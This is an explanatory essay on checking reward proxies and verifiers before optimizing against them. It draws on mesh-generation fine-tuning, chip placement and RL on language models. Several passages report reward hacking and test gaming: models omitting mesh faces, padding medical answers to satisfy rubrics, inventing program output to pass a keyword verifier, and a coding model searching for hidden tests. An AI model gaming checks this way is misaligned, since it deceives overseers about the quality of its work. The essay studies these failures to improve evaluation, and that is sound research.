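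TS = 0.4 · quad ratio + 0.2 · angle quality + 0.3 · aspect ratio + 0.1 · consistency

The quad ratio is the share of faces that are quads after merging. For angle quality, each quad gets an error equal to its four corners' total deviation from 90 degrees, divided by 360. Angle quality is 1 minus the average error over all quads. Half of the aspect-ratio term is 1 divided by the average of r, where r is the larger of a quad's two ratios between opposite sides. The other half is the average side length divided by the longest side. Consistency is the average of 1/(1 + d), where d is how much a quad's r differs from its neighbours'.

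The 12 triangles of a cube merge into six squares, and the cube gets the maximum score of 1. A sheet divided into rectangles ten times as long as they are wide still scores 0.93, because opposite sides are equal in any rectangle.

The third measure, the Hausdorff distance, compares the mesh with points sampled from the original object. It is the largest distance from any point in one set to the nearest point in the other, so one missing chair leg makes it large.

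For each of 10,000 objects, the developers generated eight meshes and compared all 28 pairs. They preferred one mesh to another only if it scored better on all three measures. Fine-tuning then raised the probability of the well-shaped faces in the preferred mesh and lowered the probability of the badly shaped faces in the other.

The boundary edge ratio is a good measure of damage only for some objects:

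| Mesh | Boundary edges | All edges | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed cube, 12 triangles | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| The same cube with one triangle missing | 3 | 18 | 0.17 |
| Correct flat sheet, 2 triangles | 4 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Correct flat sheet, 200 triangles | 40 | 320 | 0.125 |
| Closed object of 5,000 triangles with one missing | 3 | 7,500 | 0.0004 |

*Mesh-RFT* treats a ratio above 0.002 as a sign of possible holes or damage, and notes that its data consists mostly of closed meshes. Both correct sheets exceed that threshold, while the 5,000-triangle object stays below it despite a real hole. A square sheet would need about 890,000 triangles to fall below 0.002. The ratio therefore penalizes flags, leaves and other objects that should be open.

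Training reduces this problem because it compares only meshes of the same object. If all eight candidates for a flag are open, they all have a high ratio. But a candidate that turns the flag into a thin closed slab would score better on the ratio, and the Hausdorff distance would hardly change. An artist would probably reject the slab, which has twice as many faces as the flag needs.

### QuadGPT and Mesh-Pro

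*QuadGPT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to generate quads directly, because merging triangles afterwards often breaks the edge flow. The reward has two parts. The first, loop length, combines the share of faces on closed rings with the average number of faces in an open strip. The second is a fracture penalty. The model builds each mesh from bottom to top, so faces below the current working height should already have all their neighbours, and the program counts those that still have an open edge.

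A mesh counted as better than another only if it had both longer loops and fewer fractures. Liu and colleagues collected about 2,000 pairs of meshes from 500 objects and fine-tuned the model for four hours on 64 processors. They trained it on sections of meshes because a complete mesh can be too long to process at once.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mesh-Pro*, used online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps generating new meshes as it improves. It learned from 700 objects over one day. For each object it made groups of four meshes, and training favoured those with the higher reward:

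R = 0.1 · (number of rings) + (number of open strips)²

The reward is zero if the Hausdorff distance is 0.1 or more, or if a ray-casting check finds any broken face. The check sends rays towards the mesh from outside. On an intact closed surface, each ray first hits the outer side of a face, so a ray that first hits an inner side must have entered through a gap.

Zhou and colleagues introduced the ray check because earlier rewards penalized good objects for boundary edges, which often occur between an object's separate parts. The ray check avoids that error, but a single-sided leaf would still fail under the published procedure, because rays from behind hit the back of its faces.

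The formula can also reward damage to a perfect layout. A cube with each side divided into 10 by 10 quads has 30 rings and no open strips, for a reward of 3. Splitting one quad into two triangles cuts two rings open, leaving 28 rings and two strips, and raises the reward to 2.8 + 4 = 6.8. Zhou and colleagues score sections of meshes, where many rings are cut open anyway, which may be why they give strips so much weight. The model learned to make many more quads, so it evidently did not exploit this flaw on a large scale.

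Another reported problem is that, late in training, the reward may lead to unnatural edge flow around joints. This is a serious fault in an animated character, and the reward cannot detect it because it counts rings and strips regardless of where they run.

### PostMesh's self-reward

Kwon's PostMesh, from November 2026, fine-tunes MeshFlow, a fast generator that produces all parts of a mesh at once. The model learns only from its own outputs, without any meshes made by artists. Its reward has nine terms:

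| Term | What earns a high score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | The outline matches the dense mesh | 0.20 |
| Depth | Surfaces lie at the right depth | 0.20 |
| Quad strips | Quads lie on rings or on strips of at least four | 0.15 |
| Face count | The number of faces is close to a target | 0.15 |
| Topology score | Mesh-RFT's formula gives a high value | 0.10 |
| Tiny pieces | Few pieces have four faces or fewer | 0.10 |
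| Stray pieces | Loose fragments cover little area | 0.10 |
| Slivers | Little area lies in triangles with an angle under 5° | 0.05 |
| Vertices | Few vertices have two edges or fewer, or ten or more | 0.05 |

(The printed weights add up to 1.10, although the paper says they sum to 1.)

The model makes 16 meshes of each object. Gates reject any mesh that is much worse than the rest of the group in shape, flipped faces or fragmentation, regardless of its reward. The best remaining mesh becomes the preferred example, and the rejected meshes, along with any clearly worse ones, become examples to avoid. Kwon ran two rounds of 1,000 objects each, which took about ten hours in total on one processor.

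Some of these rules exist because the model exploited the reward. Without the face-count term, it learned to leave out faces. Kwon therefore added a face-count target and discarded pairs in which the preferred mesh had less than 70 percent as many faces as the other.

### Scores and judges after training

All four models improved on their structural measures, and the judges preferred the fine-tuned versions:

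| Model | Structural measure | Before → after | Judges' score, before → after | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh-RFT | Topology score (0–100) | 76.5 → 79.4 | 30% → 40% | People, number unknown |
| QuadGPT | Share of quads | 72% → 80% | 1.3 → 3.7 out of 4 | Experts, number unknown |
| Mesh-Pro | Share of quads | 55% → 81% | 0.4 → 2.4 out of 3 | Experts, number unknown |
| PostMesh | Quads on rings or long strips | 47% → 80% | Preferred to the original 80% of the time | One AI model |

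None of the three papers with human judges reports the number of judges, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. In *Mesh-RFT*, the percentages for the four versions add up to 137, so they are not shares of one vote, and the paper does not explain them. The experts' scores for QuadGPT and Mesh-Pro are average ranks among the versions compared, which show the order of preference but not how good any mesh is.

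The experts were also judging partly on what the rewards measure. Zhou and colleagues asked them to consider mainly breakage and topological quality, defined as regular structure and edge flow. This made the experts more likely to agree with the rewards than if they had judged the meshes by using them in their work.

QuadGPT's intermediate versions show that most of the improvement in the experts' score came from training on sections of meshes and penalizing fractures, which together raised it from 1.3 to 3.3. Adding a reward for loop length, the measure closest to artistic structure, raised it only to 3.7. Another version, fine-tuned on complete but simple meshes, increased the share of quads from 72 to 74 percent, yet the experts ranked it slightly lower than the original.

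PostMesh had no human study, because Kwon considered one with professional artists too costly. Instead, Claude Opus 5.5 compared unlabelled images of the meshes for 60 objects. Claude chose PostMesh over its strongest competitor, Mesh Silksong, 62.5 percent of the time, which is barely distinguishable from an even split with only 60 objects. Claude's instructions mentioned edge flow, slivers and fragments, which are also in the reward.

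The AI judge's preferences did not always match the structural scores. It preferred PostMesh to MeshAnything, an older generator, slightly more often than it preferred PostMesh to the original MeshFlow, even though MeshAnything had the highest topology score of the three (0.75, compared with 0.71 for PostMesh and 0.58 for MeshFlow). MeshAnything's shapes were much less accurate, which probably counted against it.

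Kwon's better evidence comes from properties the reward did not measure. After two rounds of subdivision, 1.5 percent of PostMesh's faces intersected others, compared with 3.4 percent for MeshFlow. The share of edges joining more than two faces, which many tools cannot handle, fell from 11.0 to 4.8 percent. These are practical advantages that the model could not have gained just by exploiting quirks in how the reward counts strips.

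### Nobody reported checking the scores with artists first

None of the four papers reports testing, before training, whether its reward agreed with artists' judgments. To filter their training data, Liu and colleagues had trained a model on 100,000 meshes that people had annotated for quality. They could have used those annotations to check whether the better meshes had longer loops. Kwon's 300 test objects came with artist-made meshes, so a simple first test would have been to check whether the artists' meshes scored higher on the reward than the generated ones. The paper does not give the artists' meshes' scores.

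Liu and colleagues had experts rank the outputs of six programs, and the published results allow a rough check after the fact. The rank correlation between the share of quads and the experts' score is 0.54 on dense AI-generated meshes and −0.03 on artists' meshes. One program, QuadriFlow, accounts for much of the weakness. It produces only quads, but came fourth on the AI-generated meshes and last on the artists' meshes, partly because the experts' scores include a zero for every object it failed to mesh. Without it, the correlations are 0.90 and 0.70. The share of quads thus tracked the experts' rankings fairly well, except for the program that produced only quads.

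Six programs are too few for a precise estimate, and the better ones also made more accurate shapes. Liu and colleagues say that their reward cannot fully capture artistic preference. Like Zhou and colleagues, they suggest training a reward model on human feedback, which would bring back the human labelling that *Mesh-RFT* set out to avoid.

### How chip designers score a layout

A section of a computer chip can contain hundreds of large components called macros, mostly blocks of memory, and millions of tiny standard cells that perform the logic. Placement means deciding where they all go. The standard score for a placement is half-perimeter wire length. For each group of points that a wire has to connect, a program draws the smallest box around them and adds the box's width and height to the total. Points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4) need a box 3 wide and 4 high, which adds 7.

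Google's reinforcement-learning method uses a broader proxy cost. With the weights in a later independent study, it is

proxy cost = wire length + 0.5 · density + 0.5 · congestion

Density measures how tightly packed the components are, and congestion estimates where the wires will need more room than there is. Lower is better for all three.

The final outcomes are timing, power and area. Designers learn the timing only after software has added the clock wiring and routed every connection. *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025) explains that worst negative slack is the largest amount by which any signal misses its deadline, and total negative slack is the sum of all the misses.

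### Does wire length predict timing?

*Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (2024) took layouts through the whole design process. Wire length estimated from all components correlated very strongly with the length of the routed wires. Wire length between macros, which many AI methods optimize, correlated only weakly with timing, power and area. *PPAPlace* (Chen and Han, 2026) reports that the correlation between macro wire length and worst slack was −0.08, and that all six AI methods in the benchmark gave worse final results than an ordinary placement program.

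Chen and Han then looked for the earliest stage at which a measurement predicts final timing. They made 20 layouts for each of ten circuits and recorded the worst slack at every stage. The table shows its rank correlation with the final value:

| Measurement | Average correlation | Range over ten circuits | Hours per layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire length after placement | −0.03 | −0.21 to 0.14 | Under 0.01 |
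| Timing estimated before clock wiring | 0.05 | −0.14 to 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Timing after clock wiring | 0.38 | −0.31 to 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Timing after global routing | 0.86 | 0.78 to 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Final timing | 1 | | 3.7 |

Global routing, which plans the approximate path of each wire, takes 12 minutes and preserves most of the final ranking. The estimate made before clock wiring, which earlier researchers had used to train predictors, is almost useless here.

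With only 20 layouts, the correlation for a single circuit is imprecise, but the average over ten circuits makes a strong relationship with wire length very unlikely. However, the layouts cover a limited range because they all came from one competent program with different settings. A layout with extremely long wires would presumably still be slow.

*See it to Place it* (2026) defends wire length as the standard objective for two reasons. Final timing also depends on many decisions made after placement, so it can reflect the work of other programs as much as the placement, and many academic test circuits lack the data needed to calculate timing. These are good reasons to report wire length when comparing placement programs, but they don't make it a good predictor of timing.

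### The dispute over Google's method

In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that reinforcement learning could produce chip layouts at least as good as those of human experts, and do so in under six hours. Critics questioned the comparison and whether anyone else could reproduce the results. In a 2022 study, researchers within Google claimed that simulated annealing, a decades-old search method that makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones over time, did better than reinforcement learning.

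Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, describe the history and have since tested AlphaChip, Google's newer release. Their original study also favoured annealing. Google's researchers replied that the study had not been peer reviewed, omitted pre-training, used too little computing power, may have stopped training too early, and relied on outdated chip technology.

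Cheng and colleagues responded by repeating the work with Google's pre-trained model, twice the suggested number of training iterations, more computing power and additional designs in a 7-nanometre technology. Simulated annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of nine cases, and AlphaChip had the lowest in the other three. For one large design, annealing used 896 processor-hours, while pre-trained AlphaChip used about 21,500.

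The final timing gave a different result. The pre-trained AlphaChip had better total slack than annealing in six of the nine cases, even though annealing usually had the lower proxy cost. Human experts did better than AlphaChip on the final measures in five of six cases with large designs. The results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in a 45-nanometre technology show how far the proxy and the timing can diverge:

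| Layout by | Proxy cost | Routed wire (metres) | Total negative slack (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.88 | 28.9 | −3,013 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.97 | 33.2 | −1,487 |
| Cadence's commercial program | 1.02 | 23.1 | −356 |
| AlphaChip, trained from scratch | 1.06 | 47.8 | −1,203 |
| RePlAce, an academic program | 1.15 | 26.9 | −868 |
| Human expert | 1.26 | 25.9 | −322 |

The layout with the best proxy cost has the worst timing, and the one with the worst proxy cost has the best timing. The rank correlation between good proxy cost and good timing is −0.83. This case is extreme; the correlation is −0.20 for MemPool Group, another large design in the same technology.

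Congestion explains part of the gap. On the large designs, AlphaChip's layouts had lower estimated congestion than the human experts' layouts, but routing software could route both with few or no rule violations. Once the wires fit, lowering congestion further brought little benefit, though it still improved the proxy cost.

The new tests resolve most but not all of the objections. Google has not released everything behind the *Nature* results, and the model Cheng and colleagues pre-trained themselves performed worse than the one Google released. They also left out a newer option that combines AlphaChip with another placement method, because they wanted to test the original claim. Their results are strong evidence that annealing lowers the proxy cost at least as well as AlphaChip does, but they do not establish that annealing makes better chips.

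### What the measurable outcome made possible

Chip researchers can calculate final timing, so Chen and Han could find a better proxy and see where it failed. They trained a neural network on 5,000 layouts to predict timing after global routing, then moved components in whatever direction improved the prediction. On one circuit, the true timing improved for about 20 steps but began to worsen after step 22, as the layout became unlike those in the training data. A proxy with a good average correlation can still fail in this way on unfamiliar outputs.

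The predictor was still useful when Chen and Han limited the optimization. On five test circuits, the full method improved the worst slack by 22 percent and the total slack by 51 percent compared with the ordinary program, measured after complete routing. On the two circuits least like the training data, the gains were 15 and 38 percent. They chose some settings on one of the five test circuits, so the averages may be slightly too favourable. DREAMPlace had the shortest estimated wire length of the earlier methods, but its worst slack was 61 percent worse than the ordinary program's.

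Designers can also use a proxy such as wire length to shortlist layouts, then choose among them by the real outcome. *DiversePlace* (2026) criticizes reinforcement-learning methods for looking for a single layout with the best proxy score. It recommends keeping a varied set of layouts with competitive wire lengths for testing at later stages.

Researchers kept optimizing wire length even though a chip's final timing can be measured, because wire length takes seconds to calculate, while final timing takes hours and often requires commercial software. Running the full calculation made it possible to tell which methods had improved the chip rather than just the score.

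Mesh generators have no equivalent of a chip's final timing. Zhou and colleagues came closest to monitoring the real goal when they plotted experts' ratings at different points in training, but they don't report the number of experts, so it is hard to tell a real decline from noise. Kwon's subdivision and unwrapping tests are objective and easy to run, but they cover only part of an artist's work. None of the four papers reports how long an artist needs to correct a generated mesh and prepare it for animation, which would be a more direct measure.

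## How to validate a verifier before and during optimization

A studio that wants to train a mesh generator on a measure like the topology score could check before and during training whether artists agree with the score. The evidence so far supports a seven-step procedure, which mainly requires experts' time.

| Step | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Name the criterion | Discussion, and sometimes the discovery that nobody can measure it |
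| Decide whether the score will be a gate or a target | Almost nothing |
| Collect outputs that vary widely in quality | Making bad outputs on purpose |
| Compare agreement with the noise ceiling | At least two experts for each output |
| Repeat the comparison on optimized outputs | New judgments at several stages of training |
| Keep a second judge that training never uses | A better judge that can't speed up training |
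| Revalidate after a change | Repeating much of the above |

### The criterion and the use

The studio's criterion might be the number of minutes an artist needs to prepare a mesh for animation. An overall rating is quicker to collect, and a checklist is quicker still, but the choice among them can reverse the result. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer medical questions. An AI verifier graded each answer against a rubric, a list of points written for that question. Three leading AI models compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They chose the trained model on 86 percent of the questions when they used the rubric, but chose the original on 78 percent when they judged overall quality without it.

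The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much wordier. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues used the better of the two verifiers they tried in this run, so the rubrics probably caused most of the damage. A team can't tell whether the training worked until it decides which of the two verdicts it cares about.

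How much further checking a score needs depends on its use. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers of robot behaviour and groups their uses by whether anything searches for high scores. Good average accuracy is enough for selecting recorded demonstrations or ranking finished control programs, because those candidates weren't produced to score well. A training reward has to meet a stricter standard, because a single kind of behaviour that wrongly scores high can make it unusable. The paper applies the same stricter standard to safety checks that allow or block a robot's next action.

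A pass/fail threshold can therefore be a target rather than a gate in the sense used so far. A coding model trained on whether all the tests pass gains nothing by scoring above the threshold, but it gains a great deal by finding any way to reach it.

### Agreement before optimization

The studio's test set would need artists' meshes, raw generator output and deliberately spoiled meshes, such as a flag thickened into a slab. A narrow range of quality would weaken the correlation, and a set without spoiled meshes would omit the faults that training is most likely to produce.

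Arunkumar and colleagues built a set like this for the pairwise test they ran before training. For 60 cases, they prepared explanations that were correct, incomplete, padded or based only on irrelevant features. The decision-only verifier preferred the worse explanation in 50 percent of pairs, no better than chance. The sufficiency check did so in about 20 percent, and a verifier that confused a few related features did so in 3 percent.

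This audit needed no training runs, and together with a short pilot it roughly predicted which verifiers would do harm. The AI judge overrated explanations at the start of training, so Arunkumar and colleagues informally expected the model to exploit it. But in the audit, the judge preferred the worse explanation only 9 percent of the time, and training on it did no measurable harm. That training result comes from a single run, however, and the audit did not predict the size of the damage when they repeated the experiment with other software.

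At least two artists should rate each mesh so that the studio can estimate the noise ceiling. If the studio plans to optimize the score, it should also calculate the score's agreement with the artists separately for the best meshes. Wan and colleagues complain that published agreement rates for robot verifiers usually come without the human judges' error rate or a confidence interval. Some are based on as few as a hundred video clips. If a verifier is right on 90 of 100 clips, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 83 and 94 percent.

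Repeated ratings can also forecast how much a little optimization should help. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, measure optimization pressure by the KL divergence from the original outputs and derive the approximation

gain in quality ≈ A√KL + B·KL

A is √2 times the correlation between the score and the human ratings, times the standard deviation of those ratings. B depends on the quality of outputs with scores far from average, so two scores with the same correlation can have different values of B. If the correlation is 0.7 and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the forecast gain at a KL of 0.1 is 0.31 when B is 0 and 0.21 when B is −1.

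On summaries, translations and stories, forecasts that included B were more accurate for new items than forecasts from A alone. But Choi and colleagues tested them only up to a KL of 0.1, which is less than the 0.19 that comes from picking the better of two outputs. When they trained a model and scored the results with a reward model, the gain was about half the idealized gain. The studio could use the forecast to learn that a score isn't worth optimizing at all, but not to predict what happens under heavy optimization.

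### How many checks are enough

Rare exploits need a separate count. If a share p of all outputs are exploits, the chance that n random outputs contain none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of finding no exploit in n random outputs falls to 5 percent when the exploit rate p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if experts check n random outputs and find no exploit, they can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 checks, or 500 hours of an expert's time at ten minutes each.

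Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for reviewers of such trials, recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. Similarly, if experts miss half of the exploits in the outputs they check, 3,000 clean checks exclude an exploit rate of 2 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* also applies the rule to subgroups of patients. For the studio, 3,000 clean checks spread evenly over ten kinds of object would exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000 overall, but only 1 in 100 for each kind.

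The bound applies only to the pool the experts sampled from. In the earlier example, picking the best of 1,000 candidates selected an exploit 63 percent of the time, although only one output in 1,000 was an exploit. To keep that rate below 5 percent, exploits would have to be rarer than about 1 in 20,000, and experts would need to check about 60,000 random outputs to establish that they were.

A team can reach the same conclusion by checking 60 winners, each the best of its own 1,000 candidates. If none of the 60 is an exploit, the rate among winners is below 3/60, or 5 percent. The computer still has to generate 60,000 outputs, but the experts judge only 60. If the team already knows how it will select outputs, checking the selected ones takes far less expert time than checking the raw ones.

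### Checks during optimization

Since quality can rise before it falls, the studio should check outputs at several levels of optimization pressure, such as the best of 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates, or at regular points in a training run. Mahmoud and colleagues checked every 25 training steps, counting the newly credited rubric points that all three outside judges rejected.

One study compared a weak verifier with a strong one. On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak verifier agreed with the outside judges on 83 percent of rubric points and the strong one on 92 percent. During training, the share of new credit that the judges rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent with the weak verifier but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the strong one. A nine-point gap in agreement before training was therefore followed by a gap of more than forty points in rejected credit. The true shares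 of undeserved credit may be higher, because a point counted as rejected only if all three judges rejected it.

The outside judges are an example of a second judge that training never uses. Wan and colleagues recommend scoring the first and last versions of a model with both the training verifier and such a panel, and reporting

share of the gain that transfers = panel's gain / training verifier's gain

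Suppose the training verifier's average score rises from 0.50 to 0.80 and the panel's rises from 0.48 to 0.57. The verifier's gain is 0.30 and the panel's is 0.09, so 30 percent of the gain transfers. A negative figure means the panel scored the trained model lower than the original. Wan and colleagues found that nobody had yet tested a learned robot verifier by searching for behaviour it wrongly accepts, so for robots this is a proposal with little supporting data.

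A second judge is useful only if it doesn't share the verifier's faults. The three judges in the medical experiment came from different companies, and they agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the judges could still share faults with the verifier, so human experts also need to check a sample of the judges' verdicts.

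The studio can also optimize against the second judge by accident, for example by trying fifty training settings and keeping the one that the panel rates highest. This optimizes against the panel much less heavily than training does against the reward, but the studio would still need fresh judgments, preferably from artists, to measure the final result.

### After a change

Validation results, much like the 3/n bound, can stop holding when the verifier's inputs change. Wan and colleagues describe a verifier whose accuracy differed by eight percentage points between recorded robot video and model-generated video of the same tasks.

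Conformal prediction, a standard technique, measures a verifier's errors on examples with known outcomes and sets a margin wide enough to cover a chosen share of them, such as 95 percent. That coverage is guaranteed for new examples as long as they come from the same distribution. Training against the verifier changes the distribution, so a margin calculated before training loses its guarantee, and one calculated midway may lose it before training ends.

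The studio would have to revalidate when it adds a new kind of object, switches to a new generator or uses the meshes for something else. A mesh that works as background scenery may be useless for a character whose elbow has to bend. If the studio keeps the original test set and its ratings, artists need to judge only the new material.

### How engineers check a mesh and its solution

Engineers separate some of these questions more clearly than AI developers do. At the 2011 workshop, John Dannenhoffer distinguished a grid's quality from its validity, which is whether it represents the object at all. Chawner lists the three types of validity check that he proposed:

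- **Type 1:** every cell has positive volume, and its faces don't cut through each other.
- **Type 2:** every interior face matches exactly one other, and every boundary face lies on the object's surface.
- **Type 3:** the boundary faces cover the whole surface and its sharp edges, and their total area matches the object's.

A mesh of perfect cubes can fail the type 3 check if it leaves out part of a wing. AI coding agents need a similar check for missing parts, because an agent can remove a defect by deleting the feature that contains it. The mesh checks have definite answers, so they work well as pass/fail requirements, but they don't measure how accurate the simulation will be.

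*CORTET*, the pipeline for meshing fetal brains, scores the shape of each tetrahedron from 0 (regular) to 1 (flat) and requires the worst in the mesh to score below 0.6. Across 194 brains, the mesh generator alone left a median of 888 tetrahedra per brain above that limit, while the full pipeline left none in any brain. The average score only fell from 0.135 to 0.129, so a limit on the average would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

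The threshold is deliberately strict. Tetrahedra tended to turn inside out at about 0.9. A published mesh that other researchers had used successfully has 15 tetrahedra above 0.6, so the gate would reject at least one mesh that works. There is less evidence on how often it accepts a mesh that fails, because *CORTET* reports only one complete simulation, and a single success rules out only failure rates above 95 percent. The main argument for the gate is the mechanics of how elements collapse.

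The pipeline also repairs its meshes with the same score that it uses to approve them, so they pass partly because they were optimized for that score. As a small check, the researchers scored three of the meshes on three shape measures that the repair step didn't use, and the worst tetrahedra scored below 0.5 on all three. They also found faults that no shape score can detect. If a mesh lists its nodes in the wrong order for the solver, the simulation can run to the end and look plausible while the tissue grows in the wrong direction, so the pipeline checks the order separately.

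*CORTET* is explicit that passing the gate means the solver won't stall, and that accuracy would need a mesh-convergence study. In such a study, engineers solve the same problem on finer and finer meshes and watch how the answer changes. For many solvers the error should shrink with the square of the cell size h, so

answer on the mesh ≈ exact answer + c·h²

for some constant c. Suppose the computed drag is 286 units on a coarse mesh, 274 with cells half as long and 271 with cells half as long again. The changes are 12 and 3. Each is a quarter of the one before, as the formula predicts, so the remaining changes should add up to about 1 and the exact answer should be near 270. The finest mesh then has an error of about 1 unit, which no measurement of its cells could have revealed.

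Two meshes are enough to calculate the 270, but a third is needed to check that the error shrinks at the expected rate. Mavriplis and colleagues call three meshes the minimum and prefer four or more. In three dimensions, halving the cell size multiplies the number of points by eight, so the finest of four meshes has 512 times as many points as the coarsest. The drag prediction workshops used smaller steps, tripling the number of points each time. Even so, their coarsest meshes, with 2 to 2.5 million points, were often too coarse for the formula to apply.

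For one aircraft shape, the computed drag fell as the mesh became finer, then rose again because the finer meshes captured more of the region where the flow separates from the wing. An engineer who extrapolated from the coarser meshes would have expected the drag to keep falling. Formulas that estimate the error from a single solution take less computation, but Mavriplis and colleagues warn that they too are reliable only once the mesh is fine enough.

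Convergence also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right for the real aircraft. In one comparison, two solvers converged to the same drag on different kinds of mesh, but both converged to a different value with another numerical scheme. The study measures only the error from the mesh, so errors in the turbulence model and the object's shape need other tests.

### How far the comparison with meshes holds

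The mesh research suggests that structural scores make good gates and poor targets, but extending that conclusion to AI outputs depends on several similarities between meshes and AI outputs, some of which are weak.

Mesh metrics ignore what the mesh is for. Nesting depth in code and the share of quads in a game model also ignore purpose, so mesh metrics are a good comparison for them. Unit tests run the program, which is more like solving the equation for a few inputs than measuring the shape of a cell. The failures of mesh metrics are therefore only weak evidence against unit tests. The maintainers' rejection of code that had passed its tests is better evidence.

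Gates on element shape are also based on theorems, which hold no matter who made the meshes. Nobody has proved a similar link between quads and artists' approval, so a threshold on the share of quads depends entirely on observed agreement with artists and could stop working when the meshes change.

The greatest difference is probably in how well researchers can measure the criterion. With a manufactured solution, they know a solver's error at every node. Many crafts have no such check. Artists disagree and their tastes change, so a study that relies on their ratings can't separate flaws in the score from flaws in the ratings as cleanly. AI verifiers can still undergo the same kind of testing as mesh metrics when they predict something that doesn't depend on opinion, such as the speed of a program or a chip.

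Mesh generators don't usually search for flaws in a metric. A smoothing program optimizes its score, but it can only move nodes. A coding model can search for the hidden tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation, and training makes any trick that works more common. A correlation with expert judgment should therefore be trusted less for an AI verifier than a similar correlation measured on ordinary meshes.

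Mesh metrics often failed to rank good meshes correctly, even though they had a measurable outcome, decades of theory and no adversary. A purely geometric reward for AI-made models is therefore unlikely to do better. The metrics' success as pass/fail gates is less likely to carry over, because it depends heavily on the theorems. Their failure at ranking is weaker evidence against AI judges that consider the whole output and its purpose, because the main fault of mesh metrics is that they can't take the solution into account.

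### The case for optimizing an imperfect verifier

Perfect verifiers exist only for a few narrow tasks, so teams usually have to train with imperfect ones. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) argue that moderate verifier errors do little harm to training. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on short Python problems. For some problems, they inverted every test result on all of the model's attempts. With correct results, the model's score on other problems rose from 0.49 to 0.89. When they inverted the results up to 20 percent of the time, the final score was on average within one percentage point of 0.89. At 30 percent it was two points below 0.89, and from 40 percent it dropped substantially.

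Inverting the verifier's results reverses the training signal, so if this happens with probability p, the average signal is 1 − 2p times the correct one. At 20 percent inversion, the signal is 40 percent weaker but still points in the right direction, which is why training can tolerate some inversion. At 50 percent, the signal vanishes. The experiments are less precise than their averages suggest, since at 20 percent inversion the true difference could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

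A model can't learn to cause random errors, but it can learn to cause errors that follow a pattern. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, made this reply with a series of arithmetic experiments in which they controlled the verifier's faults:

| Fault in the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Slower progress, similar final level |
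| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses to nearly zero |

With "Certainly", the model added the word to answers that were mostly correct. With "python", it learned to write something like a program and make up its output instead of doing the arithmetic. The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes, and a collapse was possible even when the verifier at first accepted very few wrong answers. The preference test that Arunkumar and colleagues used may be a better predictor, but it would expose the "python" fault only if someone had thought to include such an answer.

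Plesner and colleagues say that their random errors don't represent a verifier's persistent blind spots. They also replaced the tests with AI judges that guessed the results. The model started at 0.49, and its best score was 0.90 with real tests, 0.87 with a judge of 30 billion parameters, and 0.70 with one of 4 billion. These were single runs, but the model improved considerably even with the small judge. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a similar result for school mathematics. A small model rewarded only for the format of its answers got the format right 97 percent of the time, and its accuracy still rose about a third as much as with a correct grader.

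Optimizing against a flawed verifier can thus help for a while, but it is hard to know when to stop. In the experiment on medical answers, the model trained on the weak verifier improved on an independent medical benchmark until step 200, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. The weak verifier's own score kept rising almost to the end, so tracking that score alone would not have shown when to stop.

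The outside judges' scores revealed the peak, but three leading models had to grade every answer at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrank as the model learned the rubric, and stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the judges' scores. But because it measures how well the model has learned the rubric, it can't show whether the rubric itself is making the answers worse.
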